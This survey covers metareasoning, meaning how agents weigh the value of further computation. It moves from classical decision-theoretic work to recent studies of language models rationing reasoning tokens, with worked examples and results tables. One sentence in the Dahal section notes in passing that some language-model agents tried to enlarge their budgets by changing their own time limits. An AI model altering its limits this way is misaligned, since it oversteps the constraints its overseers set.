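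The problem would be easy if extra computing time brought diminishing returns in every city, as it did for Dean and Boddy's robot at the conveyor belt. But many algorithms make no progress during a set-up phase, or stall and then improve again when they switch to a different kind of change. Conitzer and Sandholm note that their proof does not rule out methods that are fast when the numbers are small.

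In the second case, a robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1. Digging is worth 5 if the robot finds gold at site A, 3 if it finds silver at site B, 2 if it finds copper at site C, and 0 if it finds nothing. The chance of gold is 1/8, and the chances of silver and copper are 1/2 each. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units, and the gold and copper tests take two each. Only the gold test can be wrong, and it is wrong one time in fifteen.

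The robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, since copper could no longer change its choice. If it doesn't, it should test for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28, compared with 2.25 for the best plan that starts with copper and 2.23 for the best that starts with gold. With three sites, one can compare all the plans by hand. In general, just finding the right first test is NP-hard, even if each option has at most one test and is worth $-1$, 0 or 1.

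In the third case, a robot reaches a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It gains 2 by descending a staircase, 1 by jumping a hole, and nothing by walking away, and a wrong guess destroys it. If it has time for one question, it should ask whether it is inside a building, because a yes would prove that the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something and listening for the impact. Neither result identifies the gap, but the robot can use the result to choose its next question, which raises the plan's value from 1/3 to 5/12. Choosing questions this way is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

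These are worst-case results, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they aren't an argument against metareasoning. But the results do make the regress more serious. In the digging problem, each test is a single step, so almost all the difficulty lies in choosing between tests.

### Dividing time between the levels

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, treat the time spent on metareasoning as one more quantity to optimise. Their agent spends time $t_m$ planning how to solve a problem, perhaps by reformulating it, and then time $t_e$ carrying out the solution. Working out the best division between the two takes $t_{mm}$, so the total is

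$$t = t_e + t_m + t_{mm}$$

In one of their models, the answer's shortfall from perfection is inversely proportional to the time spent solving, and planning makes the solver faster. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 100 points and each second costs one point. The net value is then

$$100 - \frac{100}{K\,t_e} - (t_e + t_m + t_{mm}), \qquad K = 1 + l\,t_m$$

where $K$ is the solver's speed and $l$ is the speed gained from each second of planning.

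For now, we can ignore $t_{mm}$. Without planning, the agent should solve for 10 seconds, which gives it 80 points. If $l = 0.8$, it should plan for 3.75 seconds, which makes the solver four times as fast, and then solve for 5 seconds. The answer is worth 95 points, and subtracting 8.75 for the time leaves 86.25. After that, another second of planning would add about as much value as another second of solving, and either would add less than the point subtracted for the extra time.

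Planning takes 43% of the time here, so a rule that limited metareasoning to, say, a tenth of the total would do worse. But if $l$ is 0.1 or less, the agent shouldn't plan at all. Horvitz and Breese make the general point that the best share of time for metareasoning can be large or zero, depending on the problem.

Their model has an exact solution, which in this case is

$$t_m^* = \frac{1}{l}\Big(\sqrt[3]{100\,l^2} - 1\Big)$$

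A computer can evaluate this formula in the same short time for every problem. Horvitz and Breese therefore treat this time, $t_{mm}$, as a small constant and set it to a hundredth of a second in a related example.

The regress stops at the third level because somebody has already derived the formula and measured $l$. The agent can account for the fixed time this last analysis takes, but it can't decide whether to spend that time. If the analysis took seven seconds, the delay would lose more than the 6.25 points that planning gains, and the agent would find this out only after the seven seconds had passed.

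### Making do with rough estimates

Few problems have a formula like that. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) consider an agent that must choose at every step between acting on its current plan and improving the plan while the world keeps changing. In one example, a Mars rover must decide what to do as a sandstorm approaches.

For a given planning program, finding the best times to think and act is at most polynomially harder than running the program to the end, which looks encouraging. This doesn't contradict Conitzer and Sandholm's results, because their agents choose among many computations. The agent in this proof has only one line of thought and decides at each point whether to continue it.

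The proof works by running the planner until it finishes, recording every stage, and then calculating at which stages the agent should have stopped. An agent that did this would already have the finished plan. It would also have to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which brings back the regress. Lin and colleagues conclude that optimal metareasoning is impractical and look for an approximation that takes little computation.

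The planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action and recommends the action with the lowest bound. Thinking lowers these bounds, and the agent assumes that the next round will lower each one by some fraction of its last drop, with every fraction between 0 and 1 equally likely. In the better of the two versions tested, the fraction is the same for all actions.

Suppose action A has a bound of 100, which fell by 4 last time, and action B has a bound of 103, which fell by 10. If the next drops are more than half as large as the last ones, B's bound will fall below A's. The probability of this is one half, and B would then be better by 1.5 on average. Another round of thinking is therefore worth 0.75, and the agent should think if the round costs less than that. Like Russell and Wefald's myopic rule, the calculation assumes the agent won't think again after this round, although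 the agent repeats the calculation at every step.

Lin and colleagues measure how much an agent could gain from metareasoning with the metareasoning gap, which is the expected cost of following the agent's initial plan divided by the expected cost under optimal metareasoning. Nobody can compute the second number in practice, so they replace it with the cost of the best possible plan when thinking is free, which gives an upper limit on the gap. They test the method on a 100-by-100 windy grid, with 1,000 runs for each condition.

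| Test world | Upper limit on the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays put while thinking, cost of thinking varies | 10.5 | Beat every simpler rule at every cost |
| Agent stays put while thinking, cost of acting varies | 11.3 | Beat every simpler rule at every cost |
| Thinking and acting are very expensive at the start | 8.6 | Did well by moving away before thinking further |
| Wind carries the agent off while it thinks | 3.8 | Little gain, and the agent sometimes got stuck |
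| As above, with an extra wind that helps it recover | 1.8 | Much better than without the extra wind |

The simpler rules included thinking for a fixed number of rounds before setting out and thinking with a fixed probability at each step. Lin and colleagues' method beat these rules in the first two worlds, even when the rules used their best settings, which an agent wouldn't know in advance.

In the fourth world, the best approach was to think very briefly and then act. The agent sometimes drifted to a square it had never visited, where it had no record of earlier drops in the bounds. It had to think to get one, but while it thought, the wind carried it to another unfamiliar square. The method did better in the fifth world, even though the limit on the gap at the starting square was smaller there, so that gap is an imperfect guide to how useful metareasoning will be. Lin and colleagues note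 that the extra wind narrowed the gap at the start but widened it at many other squares.

They also tried looking several rounds of thinking ahead, which should have corrected the rule's short-sightedness. Performance got worse, because each prediction relied on earlier ones and the errors accumulated. The method they kept needs little computation at each step, but it isn't guaranteed to choose the best time to think, and it doesn't compare its own running time with the benefit.

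### Learning the policy in advance

Another option is to settle, before the agent starts work, how it will choose its computations. In bounded optimality, the designer decides this. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) leave it to a learning program, using a method called Bayesian metalevel policy search.

The method relies on two quantities that are much easier to calculate than the true value of a computation: the myopic value, which is usually too low, and the value of perfect information, which is too high. The true benefit should lie somewhere in between, and the method estimates it with a weighted average:

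$$\widehat{VOC} = w_1\,VOI_1 + w_2\,VPI + w_3\,VPI_{sub} - w_4\,c$$

Here $VOI_1$ is the myopic value before subtracting the cost, and $VPI$ is the value of perfect information. $VPI_{sub}$ is the value of perfect information about only the facts relevant to this computation, such as the risk to one city when the agent must decide which of several to evacuate. The first three weights add up to 1. The weight on the cost $c$ is at least 1, because a computation may be useful only if the agent performs others after it, which also have costs.

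In the earlier choice between two treatments, with a cost of 0.01 per simulation, the myopic rule stopped after one success, although continuing was slightly better. After that success, perfect information is worth about 0.042. With weights of 0.7 on the myopic value, 0.3 on perfect information and 1 on the cost, the estimate is $0.3 \times 0.042 - 0.01$, or about 0.0025, so the agent runs a second simulation. If that also succeeds, perfect information is worth only 0.016 and the estimate is negative, so the agent stops. The optimal policy makes the same two choices.

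To find good weights, a search program tries different combinations on thousands of simulated problems and keeps the one with the best average result. The search is quick because only three weights can be set freely. In a problem about when to stop gathering evidence, Callaway and colleagues also fitted the weights directly to the true values. When the penalty for each computation was low, the value of perfect information had the larger weight. When the penalty was high, the myopic value had all the weight, which makes sense because an agent that can justify only one computation has no reason to look further ahead.

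For choices among two to five options, the learned policy achieved 99.1% of the optimal score. It averaged 0.654, compared with 0.60 for the myopic rule and 0.58 for a standard deep reinforcement learning program that had trained on more than five times as many problems. Hay and colleagues' blinkered policy scored slightly higher, at 0.656, but it doesn't apply directly to sequences of actions. On small planning problems, the learned policy reached 98.4% of the optimum and beat an extended version of the blinkered policy. Callaway and colleagues could check it against the optimum only for plans of two or three steps, because computing the optimum for longer ones would have taken more than six hours.

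Callaway and colleagues also tested whether the method was worth its running time. In their test problem, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and one supercomputer for simulating the damage. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit. Choosing the next simulation took 1 to 3 milliseconds, but they counted it as 3.6 seconds. Even so, the manager lost time for at most one simulation in the 24 hours, and the learned policy made better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities.

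This accounting leaves out training time. Callaway and colleagues recommend the method for problems that recur often enough to make the training worthwhile and whose ordinary computations are demanding. Conlisk's conditions for gradual adjustment also apply here, since weights learned on one kind of problem may work poorly on another. The method also assumes the agent has an exact model of how its own computations work.

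### When the world is uncertain too

*A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* applies metareasoning to a gambler who doesn't know how often each slot machine pays. The gambler can learn by pulling an arm or by thinking further ahead about what future pulls might reveal. The model therefore has to track what the gambler believes about the machines and which possible futures the gambler has considered, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pulls.

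Two theorems make the problem manageable. The first is that an optimal gambler thinks before a pull only if the thinking will change which arm it pulls. Sezener and Dayan showed that a computation can improve a later step of a plan without changing the first step, but this gambler can postpone such a computation until it reaches the later step, which may never happen. The second theorem is that further thought never lowers the gambler's estimate of an arm's value. The gambler can therefore stop thinking if one arm already looks at least as good as the others could after unlimited thought.

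Even with these shortcuts, the solution is approximate. It allows at most one computation before each pull, though allowing up to eight gave the same results. As the penalty for thinking increases, the simulated gambler explores less and repeats its choices more often, as people do under time pressure or when they have to keep other things in mind. The researchers, not the gambler, calculate the policy, and they acknowledge that work on metareasoning usually describes the best policy without explaining how an agent, or evolution, would find it.

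### Where the regress stops

All these methods end the regress with a fixed procedure at the top that doesn't examine itself. Horvitz and Breese's agent evaluates a formula, Lin and colleagues' agent extrapolates from the last drop in its bounds, and Callaway and colleagues' agent applies weights chosen before it started. None of these agents considers whether a different formula, rule or set of weights would be better. A designer could add a level that does, but the new level would itself go unexamined, and by Lipman's result it couldn't resolve the uncertainty about itself.

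Stopping there can still be reasonable if someone outside the agent has evidence that the procedure is worth the computation it takes on the problems the agent will face. In the tornado test, for example, the policy's formula doesn't include the milliseconds needed to evaluate it. Callaway and colleagues counted that time themselves when they calculated how many simulations would fit into a day.

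## How well do language models judge what their reasoning is worth?

Callaway and colleagues could train a policy for their emergency manager because they had an exact model of what each simulation might reveal. Nobody has a model like that for the reasoning of a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many of these programs write out their working, called a chain of thought, before answering a question. A longer chain takes more computation but may not improve the answer.

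De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues applied the classical formula to this problem in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024). They treated each token in the chain as a computation and each possible answer as an action.

### Rewarding a chain of thought

For a question $x$ with right answer $y$, the reward for writing the chain $z$ is

$$R(x,y,z) = \log \pi(y \mid z,x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

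where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the right answer immediately, $\pi(y \mid z,x)$ is that probability once it has written the chain, $l(z)$ is the number of tokens in the chain, and $\gamma$ is the price of a token, which De Sabbata and colleagues set at 0.1.

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly without any working. A chain of 40 tokens raises the chance to 80%, and another of 60 tokens raises it to 90%. The benefits are 1.39 and 1.50, and the length penalties are 4 and 6, so the rewards are about $-2.6$ and $-4.5$. Training only compares chains written for the same question, so it favours the shorter one here even though both rewards are negative. With a penalty of 0.1 per token, ten extra tokens raise the reward only if they make the right answer more than about 2.7 times as likely.

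In classical metareasoning, an agent predicts the value of a computation from its own beliefs before running it. This reward scores a chain of reasoning after it has been generated, and calculating it requires the right answer. Researchers can therefore use it only in training, on questions with known answers.

De Sabbata and colleagues started with two pretrained models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and questions on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. In each round, the model wrote four chains of reasoning per question. The training program scored the chains, kept those that beat the average for their question, and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them. That copy wrote the chains for the next round. The researchers ran five rounds, starting with 1,024 questions and building up to 4,096.

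They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that uses a similar loop but keeps any chain of reasoning that ends in the right answer, whatever its length. The smaller model averaged 171 tokens per answer, compared with 223 under STaR (23% fewer), and the larger one averaged 146, compared with 215 (32% fewer). Accuracy was slightly higher for both, but the differences were within the margin of error. The two models also used 35% and 42% fewer tokens than the original models prompted with worked examples.

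A model could also save tokens by writing less on every question, so De Sabbata and colleagues checked whether the models adjusted their length to the question. They called a question easy if the original model could answer it without any working. After training with their method, the smaller model's chains were 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% under STaR. For the larger model, the difference was 36% under both methods, up from about 24% before training. Its chains were shorter than under STaR, but their length was no better adjusted to difficulty.

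### A habit or an estimate?

A trained model can't calculate the reward for a new question because it doesn't have the right answer. It may have learned to estimate from the question how much a longer chain of reasoning would help, or it may only have learned to write tersely and show more working for anything that looks like arithmetic. In the second case, the habit would still be useful, and the reward that produced it does weigh the benefit of reasoning against the computation it takes. But the model would not be estimating the value of its reasoning, so it would not be metareasoning in the sense used so far.

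Changing the stakes can distinguish an agent that weighs benefit against cost from one that is brief out of habit. The first should put more effort into a question when the answer is worth more, while the second has no reason to. De Sabbata and colleagues' experiments can't settle which kind of agent they produced, because every right answer counted equally and the cost per token never changed. Some later work was purely theoretical, such as *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025), which related the reward to psychological theories of how people monitor their own thinking. A study from August 2026 did change the stakes.

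### Exams with one budget

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave language models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at once, and had one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could take the questions in any order, skip some, or come back to them. Once the budget ran out, the researchers asked for its answers, and the tokens it used to give them didn't count towards the budget.

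The tests covered seven models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and 14B, Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. None was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the results may not apply to those.

There were 50 exams of each length. Fan and colleagues reused the same questions in different orders and with different point values to see which of these a model responded to. The table gives rank correlations, which run from $-1$ to 1 and are near zero when two things are unrelated. "Effort" is the number of tokens spent on a question. A model has "covered" a question if it spent at least 200 tokens on it or worked on it at two or more separate times.

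| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Questions covered (five open models) | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Questions given no tokens (five open models) | 16% | 33% | 51% |

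The models mostly worked through the exam in order and ran out of tokens before the end. The five open models, which the researchers ran themselves, covered an average of 4.0 questions in the shortest exams and only 8.1 in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash covered 64% of the questions in the shortest exams and 23% in the longest.

Answering questions in the order they appear is as good as any other order if they are all worth the same and a model can't tell which ones are easy. The low correlation with point value is harder to justify, because each question in the exams used for that row was randomly assigned a value between 1 and 15 points. Even a model with no idea how long the questions would take could have started with the 15-point ones.

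The models put more effort into harder questions, but the difference was smaller in longer exams, where planning mattered most. Fan and colleagues infer that the models reacted to difficulty once they were working on a question and had not planned for it.

To find out which questions were worth attempting, they also gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. They calculated a question's value per token by dividing its points by the tokens the model had used, and set the value to zero if the model got the answer wrong. In ten-question exams with random point values, arranged from easy to hard, the questions a model covered overlapped by 59% with the same number of questions that had the highest value per token for that model, exactly the overlap expected by chance. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. About a third of the tokens went on questions that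 the same model had failed with the larger budget.

Another test gave the easiest questions the most points and put the hardest first. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still worked roughly in order and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy questions came first. Most of the other models lost little or nothing. Qwen3-32B tended to start with the easier, higher-scoring questions near the end, and scored slightly higher than when they came first.

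Telling the models to plan their token use raised the open models' coverage of the 20-question exams from 40% to 54%, but the correlation between effort and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. They spread their tokens more evenly without directing them to the questions with the most points.

The models would often have scored higher if they had divided the budget equally. Fan and colleagues tested this by giving each question separately, with an equal share of the budget, and comparing the scores with those from the shared exams. Scores with the shared budget were 2.6 percentage points higher on average with five questions, but 5.0 points lower with 20, and all seven models did worse on the 20-question exams than on the separate questions. Some of that loss may have come from the 20 questions interfering with each other in one prompt, rather than from how the models divided the budget.

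Four of the models also took exams on predicting the output of short computer programs, and the correlation between effort and point value was again close to zero.

### Training a model to ration its tokens

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing computing time optimally can be very hard, but the models in the exam study fell well short of what even simple rules could achieve. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) showed that training can help. It used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and sets of three mathematics problems, with a budget of 1,024 or 512 tokens for each set. The model had to take the problems in order but could skip any of them.

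Zhao and colleagues trained a model to predict, before each problem, whether its solution would take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or whether the problem was not worth attempting. They first trained it on its own correct solutions, labelled with the number of tokens used. Problems it had failed on every attempt were labelled as ones to skip. They then used reinforcement learning on whole exams with a budget of 1,024 tokens. The model earned a reward for a problem only if its answer was right and the length fell within the predicted range.

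The table gives average scores out of three. The mixed and hard-first papers contain the same problems in different orders.

| Model | Mixed order, 1,024 tokens | Mixed order, 512 tokens | Hard first, 1,024 tokens | Hard first, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Trained with cost predictions | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Trained without cost predictions | 1.21 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.68 |
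| DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model | 1.33 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

The third row bears on whether the model follows a habit or uses an estimate. It shows a version that Zhao and colleagues trained by rewarding only correct answers, without cost predictions. This version did slightly better than the one with cost predictions at the budget used in training, so a habit that suited that budget was enough there. When they halved the budget, the version with cost predictions did better by 0.17 and 0.25 points. An explicit estimate seems to help when conditions change, as one would expect if the model uses the estimate to decide.

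The predicted cost level matched the actual one 87% to 92% of the time. That may overstate the model's foresight, since it could make a prediction come true by writing to the predicted length. The predictions also concern cost more than benefit. The model judges benefit only when deciding whether to skip, which it learned from problems it had repeatedly failed.

### Giving the decision to a separate controller

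*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) left the reasoning model unchanged and trained a second model, with 4 billion parameters, to supervise it. At the ends of paragraphs, this controller reads the reasoning so far and either lets the reasoner continue or tells it to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or finish. This resembles monitoring an anytime algorithm, except that the controller has no performance profile and must judge progress from the text.

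The training reward depends on the outcome of several attempts at the same question. Suppose that three attempts are correct and use 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, while a fourth is wrong. The correct ones get 1.5, 1.25 and 1, and the wrong one gets $-1$ whatever its length. The effect of an extra token on the reward therefore varies, because it depends on how an attempt's length compares with that of the other correct attempts. The reward also doesn't count the tokens the controller uses, though Wen and colleagues report that the whole system still answered faster with the same amount of graphics memory.

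The controller raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models in the exam study, from 53.3% to 59.0% on four sets of mathematics and science questions, and cut the tokens it wrote by 47%. With no further training, the same controller raised Qwen3-14B from 71.0% to 74.1% and cut its tokens by 54%. On a standard mathematics test, it let the reasoner continue more often on the hardest problems (77% of the time) than on the easiest (66%).

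Wen and colleagues also prompted five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to act as the controller. On the same mathematics test, the reasoner scored 85.2% on its own, 88.0% with the trained controller, and between 71.4% and 84.6% with the prompted ones. GPT-5.6-Luna saved the most tokens, but the reasoner's accuracy fell to 76.4%. On the science questions, the reasoner scored higher with four of the five prompted models than it did on its own. None of the five had been trained for the task, so the comparison mainly shows that a model can be good at solving problems without being good at deciding when another model should stop.

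The trained controller acts on the state of the reasoning, so the system as a whole regulates its own thinking. But the controller wasn't trained to predict how much another paragraph would improve the answer, and it may not estimate this at all. The designers set the balance between accuracy and length. When they doubled the bonus for brevity, the reasoner wrote even less and its score on the mathematics test fell to 82.0%, below its score without the controller.

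Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, made the metalevel decision explicit. In their Meta-Reasoning Agent, a controller assigns tasks to workers. In each cycle, the controller assesses what the workers have found, proposes several next steps, evaluates them against the remaining budget, and dispatches one. It might, for example, have a worker check one doubtful step in a proof instead of starting a new proof. This is close to the classical procedure of comparing possible computations before running one, although the controller judges them in words instead of calculating their values. The controller's own calls to the language model also count against the budget.

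Dahal and colleagues compared this agent with a "direct control" version on four benchmarks, using three language models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8). Direct control used the same workers but chose each step in a single call that included the whole history. At the largest budgets, which were 100 calls per problem on the reasoning benchmarks and 1,200 on the programming one, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all twelve comparisons. Its average gain on each benchmark was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. The programming benchmark requires the agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. With GPT-5.5, the Meta-Reasoning Agent passed 71.5% of the hidden tests, compared with 63.7% for direct control and 58.0% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

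Part of this gain came from using more calls. With GPT-5.5, direct control used only about 18% of its 1,200-call limit, whereas the Meta-Reasoning Agent used 89% to 101% across the three models. (Workers already running could take it slightly over the limit.) The benchmark gave no credit for unused calls, so an agent had no reason to save them. It would have a reason if each call reduced its utility, as in the classical model.

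Using more calls doesn't fully explain the Meta-Reasoning Agent's gain. When the budget grew from 400 to 1,200 calls, direct control with Opus 4.8 doubled its use from 376 to 768 calls, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. The Meta-Reasoning Agent's score rose from 56.6% to 67.2%, moving from well behind direct control to slightly ahead. At 400 calls, the controller's overhead apparently took up too much of the budget. Using up a budget is also different from trying to increase it, as some other language-model agents have done by changing their time limits.

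The controller sometimes judged finished work much better than the workers did. For proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranking by the workers' confidence put a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 88% for the controller's verdicts. The difference was smaller with the other two models.

### When more thinking makes the decision worse

The classical proof that a computation's expected benefit is never negative, not counting the time and resources it uses, assumes that the agent can ignore the result. Economists make a similar assumption, called free disposal, that people can throw away anything unwanted at no cost.

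In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this fails for some language-model agents. They tested three small models on six tasks, including fact-checking, online shopping and programming. At any step, the agent could take the first action it thought of or run extra computation, such as simulating several actions and choosing the one that seemed to work best. They measured the benefit of the extra computation as the difference in expected results between the action chosen after it and the first action.

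Extra computation sometimes made agents less successful. In the Plancraft planning task, a Qwen3-4B agent succeeded 29.8% of the time without extra computation and 16.3% of the time with a rule that spent a fixed budget on it. In the fact-checking task, a method that used more computation when several sampled actions disagreed took 16 times as many tokens and lowered the success rate from 37.0% to 32.2%.

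These agents had no independent way to recognise a bad result, so they couldn't safely ignore one. The same model proposed the first action and judged the simulations, and the agent acted on that judgement. Suppose the first action succeeds half the time, and the extra computation replaces it in 40% of cases with one that succeeds only 35% of the time. The success rate then falls from 50% to 44%, even before counting the time and compute used, so an agent with accurate estimates of these success rates would keep its first action.

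This is compatible with the classical proof, which concerns what an agent expects by its own probabilities, while Li and colleagues measured what happened to agents that trusted their own evaluations too much. De Sabbata and colleagues' reward already allows for such harm, because a chain that makes the right answer less likely has a negative benefit even before the penalty for its length. Dahal and colleagues also saw signs of it on chess problems, where their Meta-Reasoning Agent did worse than direct control. A preliminary look at the runs suggested that further checking had unsettled answers that were already right.

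An agent that computes more only when it is uncertain may not avoid the harm. In the classical theory, uncertainty was a poor guide because it could be high where nothing was at stake. For Li and colleagues' agents, even the direction of the relationship varied by model. On the fact-checking task, greater uncertainty about the next token correlated with more benefit from extra computation for Llama-3.1-8B (0.43) but less benefit for Phi-3.5-mini ($-0.16$). Li and colleagues suggest that uncertainty can have two sources. If an agent has several workable options, simulating them helps it choose. If it lacks the necessary evidence, the simulations lack it too and may make the error worse.

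They addressed this by learning from experience when extra computation helps. During a trial period, the agent decided at random whether to run the extra computation. Whenever it did, the researchers tried both the original action and the new one from the same point and recorded whether the new one did better. They fitted a simple formula to predict whether the new action would do better from features such as the number of steps taken so far. Of the methods described here, this comes closest to estimating the value of a computation before running it, but it needs a separate trial period for each combination of model and task.

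Agents using the formula had the highest success rate of the methods compared in 16 of the 18 combinations. When Li and colleagues reversed the formula's signs, so that the agent computed more where it should have computed less, success on the fact-checking task with Qwen3-4B fell from 49.8% to 13.0%. On Plancraft, the same model succeeded 23.3% of the time with the formula. This was the best result among the methods that decided when to compute, but it was below the 29.8% the model achieved with no extra computation.

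## What did the classical agents know about their own computing?

Li and colleagues' formula gave a language-model agent an estimate of when further computation would help. The classical agents of the 1980s and 1990s also used such estimates, along with run times, prices and deadlines, but some of this information was never inside the agent.

A designer could build the earlier route planner, whose best stopping time is 27.9 seconds, in three ways. The planner could store its performance profile and the loss from each second of delay, and calculate the stopping time itself. It could store only a precomputed table that gives "stop" or "continue" for each time and level of quality. Or it could contain only an instruction to stop after 27.9 seconds, which the designer calculated from the profile and the loss without storing either in the planner.

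All three planners stop at the same moment if the route improves as expected, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. But only the first represents how its answers improve and what its time costs. If the cost of each second doubled, only that planner could work out that it should stop after 17.9 seconds.

### Where each system kept its information

The table compares three kinds of program with a mathematical model, the metalevel decision process. "Agent" means the running agent used the information, "compiled" means someone prepared it in advance and the agent looked it up, and "designer" means it appeared only in the designer's analysis.

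| | Protos | Russell and Wefald's search programs | Metalevel decision process | Mail sorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run time | Agent | Agent, as the length of a search step | Absent | Designer |
| Expected benefit of computing | Agent, with compiled averages for a quick first check | Agent, using compiled statistics | Agent | Designer |
| Cost of time or computation | Compiled, for each type of decision | A constant set in advance | One fixed number | Designer |
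| Deadline | Optional, as part of the cost | No separate entry | Absent unless added to the state | Designer, though the agent perceives its arrival |
| The computer as an object, its owner, its power supply | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Whether the agent will go on running | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### In Protos, the price of time was a fact about the patient

Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action under Bounded Resources*, a doctoral dissertation, gives the most detailed of these specifications. In one example, a patient suddenly has very low blood pressure, a very fast heartbeat and too little oxygen in the blood. The cause may be a loss of fluid or a failing heart. Doctors treat the first by giving fluid and the second partly by removing it, so the wrong treatment could threaten the patient's life. Protos received this table of values:

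| Outcome | Value if treated at once | Loss from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid loss, treated as fluid loss | 1.00 | 0.01% per second |
| Fluid loss, treated as heart failure | 0.40 | None |
| Heart failure, treated as heart failure | 0.20 | 0.1% per second |
| Heart failure, treated as fluid loss | 0.05 | None |

Horvitz made the losses from delay larger than most medical cases would justify, to show how the program worked. Protos also had a list of 108 subproblems, ranked by how much each would narrow the bounds on the probability of heart failure. Each took about eight seconds to solve, and solving them all would have taken 865 seconds. Protos solved one and recommended treating for fluid loss after nine seconds. It also counted the time its metareasoning took as part of the delay, so it represented that part of its own computing too.

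All the losses in the table are to the patient. A companion program called Puma could adjust them using the patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The table has no entry for electricity or computer use, so Protos had detailed information about how its thinking could harm the patient but none about the machine it ran on.

Horvitz mentions in a footnote that the number of seconds per subproblem depends on both the hardware and how the program is written, and that recent engineering had roughly doubled the speed on the network used here. Protos would represent either a faster processor or better code simply as a shorter run time.

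Some of the compiled information came from the agent's own experience. Ranking the subproblems for a new case took some time, so Protos first made a quick check using the average rate at which the bounds had narrowed in earlier cases. If the check suggested that computing wasn't worthwhile, Protos recommended a treatment immediately. Otherwise it did the full ranking and then added the new figures to the average.

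### Prices without an explanation

MGSS2, the later of the two Othello programs, calculated the benefit of a search step while it played, but it took the probabilities from statistics prepared in advance. Russell and Subramanian describe Russell and Wefald's general method as "precompiling certain aspects of metareasoning". Russell set the time cost by hand for each match. The program could use this number to decide when to stop, but it had no information about why a second was worth that much.

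The metalevel decision process contains even less information about cost. Its cost per computation, $c$, could stand for seconds, money or electricity, and the model would work the same way. An agent following the optimal policy might not need to store $c$. In the earlier choice between two treatments, a designer could list in advance whether to run another simulation after each possible number of successes and failures. The agent would then need only the list and the two counts. An agent using the myopic rule would still need $c$, because it compares the benefit of each computation with $c$ before running it.

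### The mail sorter had almost no self-knowledge

Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as "external to the agent". Deadlines are mostly external too, because a deadline is a time after which acting is worth less. A program can therefore be the best one for a particular deadline without containing any information about it. In their three-procedure example, with 6 seconds available, the best program just runs the medium procedure, and it doesn't need to contain the time limit or the procedure's quality of 0.5.

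The same is true of the mail sorter. To find the best sequence of networks, its designer needs to know the run time and accuracy of all 40 networks, the probability distribution of the next letter's arrival time, and the longest run time the machine allows. If run time is proportional to network size, for example, that limit is the run time of the largest network that fits on the machine. The designer's method turns these figures into an ordered list of networks.

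While it sorts, the machine needs only its list of networks, its place in the list and the best answer so far, and it gets a signal when the next letter arrives. It needn't store the networks' accuracies, because the list can run from least to most accurate, so the latest answer is always the best. After each letter, the machine returns to its initial state, so it keeps no record of how long its networks took.

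The sorter's designer weighed the cost of its computation once, and the sorter runs the resulting list, so calling it an agent that weighs the cost of its own computation would be misleading.

### What the specifications left out

None of these specifications describes the computer as an object that somebody owns, powers and might replace, or represents whether the agent will still be running tomorrow. The metalevel decision process has a stopped state, and Protos decides when to halt, but in both cases stopping only means that the agent has finished deliberating and is ready to act.

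In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, the machine is separate from the environment that the agent perceives. What the agent perceives at time $t$ is

$$O(t) = f_p(X(t))$$

where $X(t)$ is the state of the environment and $f_p$ determines which parts of it the agent can observe. The machine $M$, which they call a "fixed interpreter" for the program, isn't part of $X$.

The definitions allow an agent to learn some things about its machine. A chess program can perceive the flag on its clock falling, which means it has lost on time. If it could also read the clock, it could estimate its own speed by counting the positions it examined in a minute. The best program for some machine might well do this, but it would learn only how fast it was running and would have no description of the processor.

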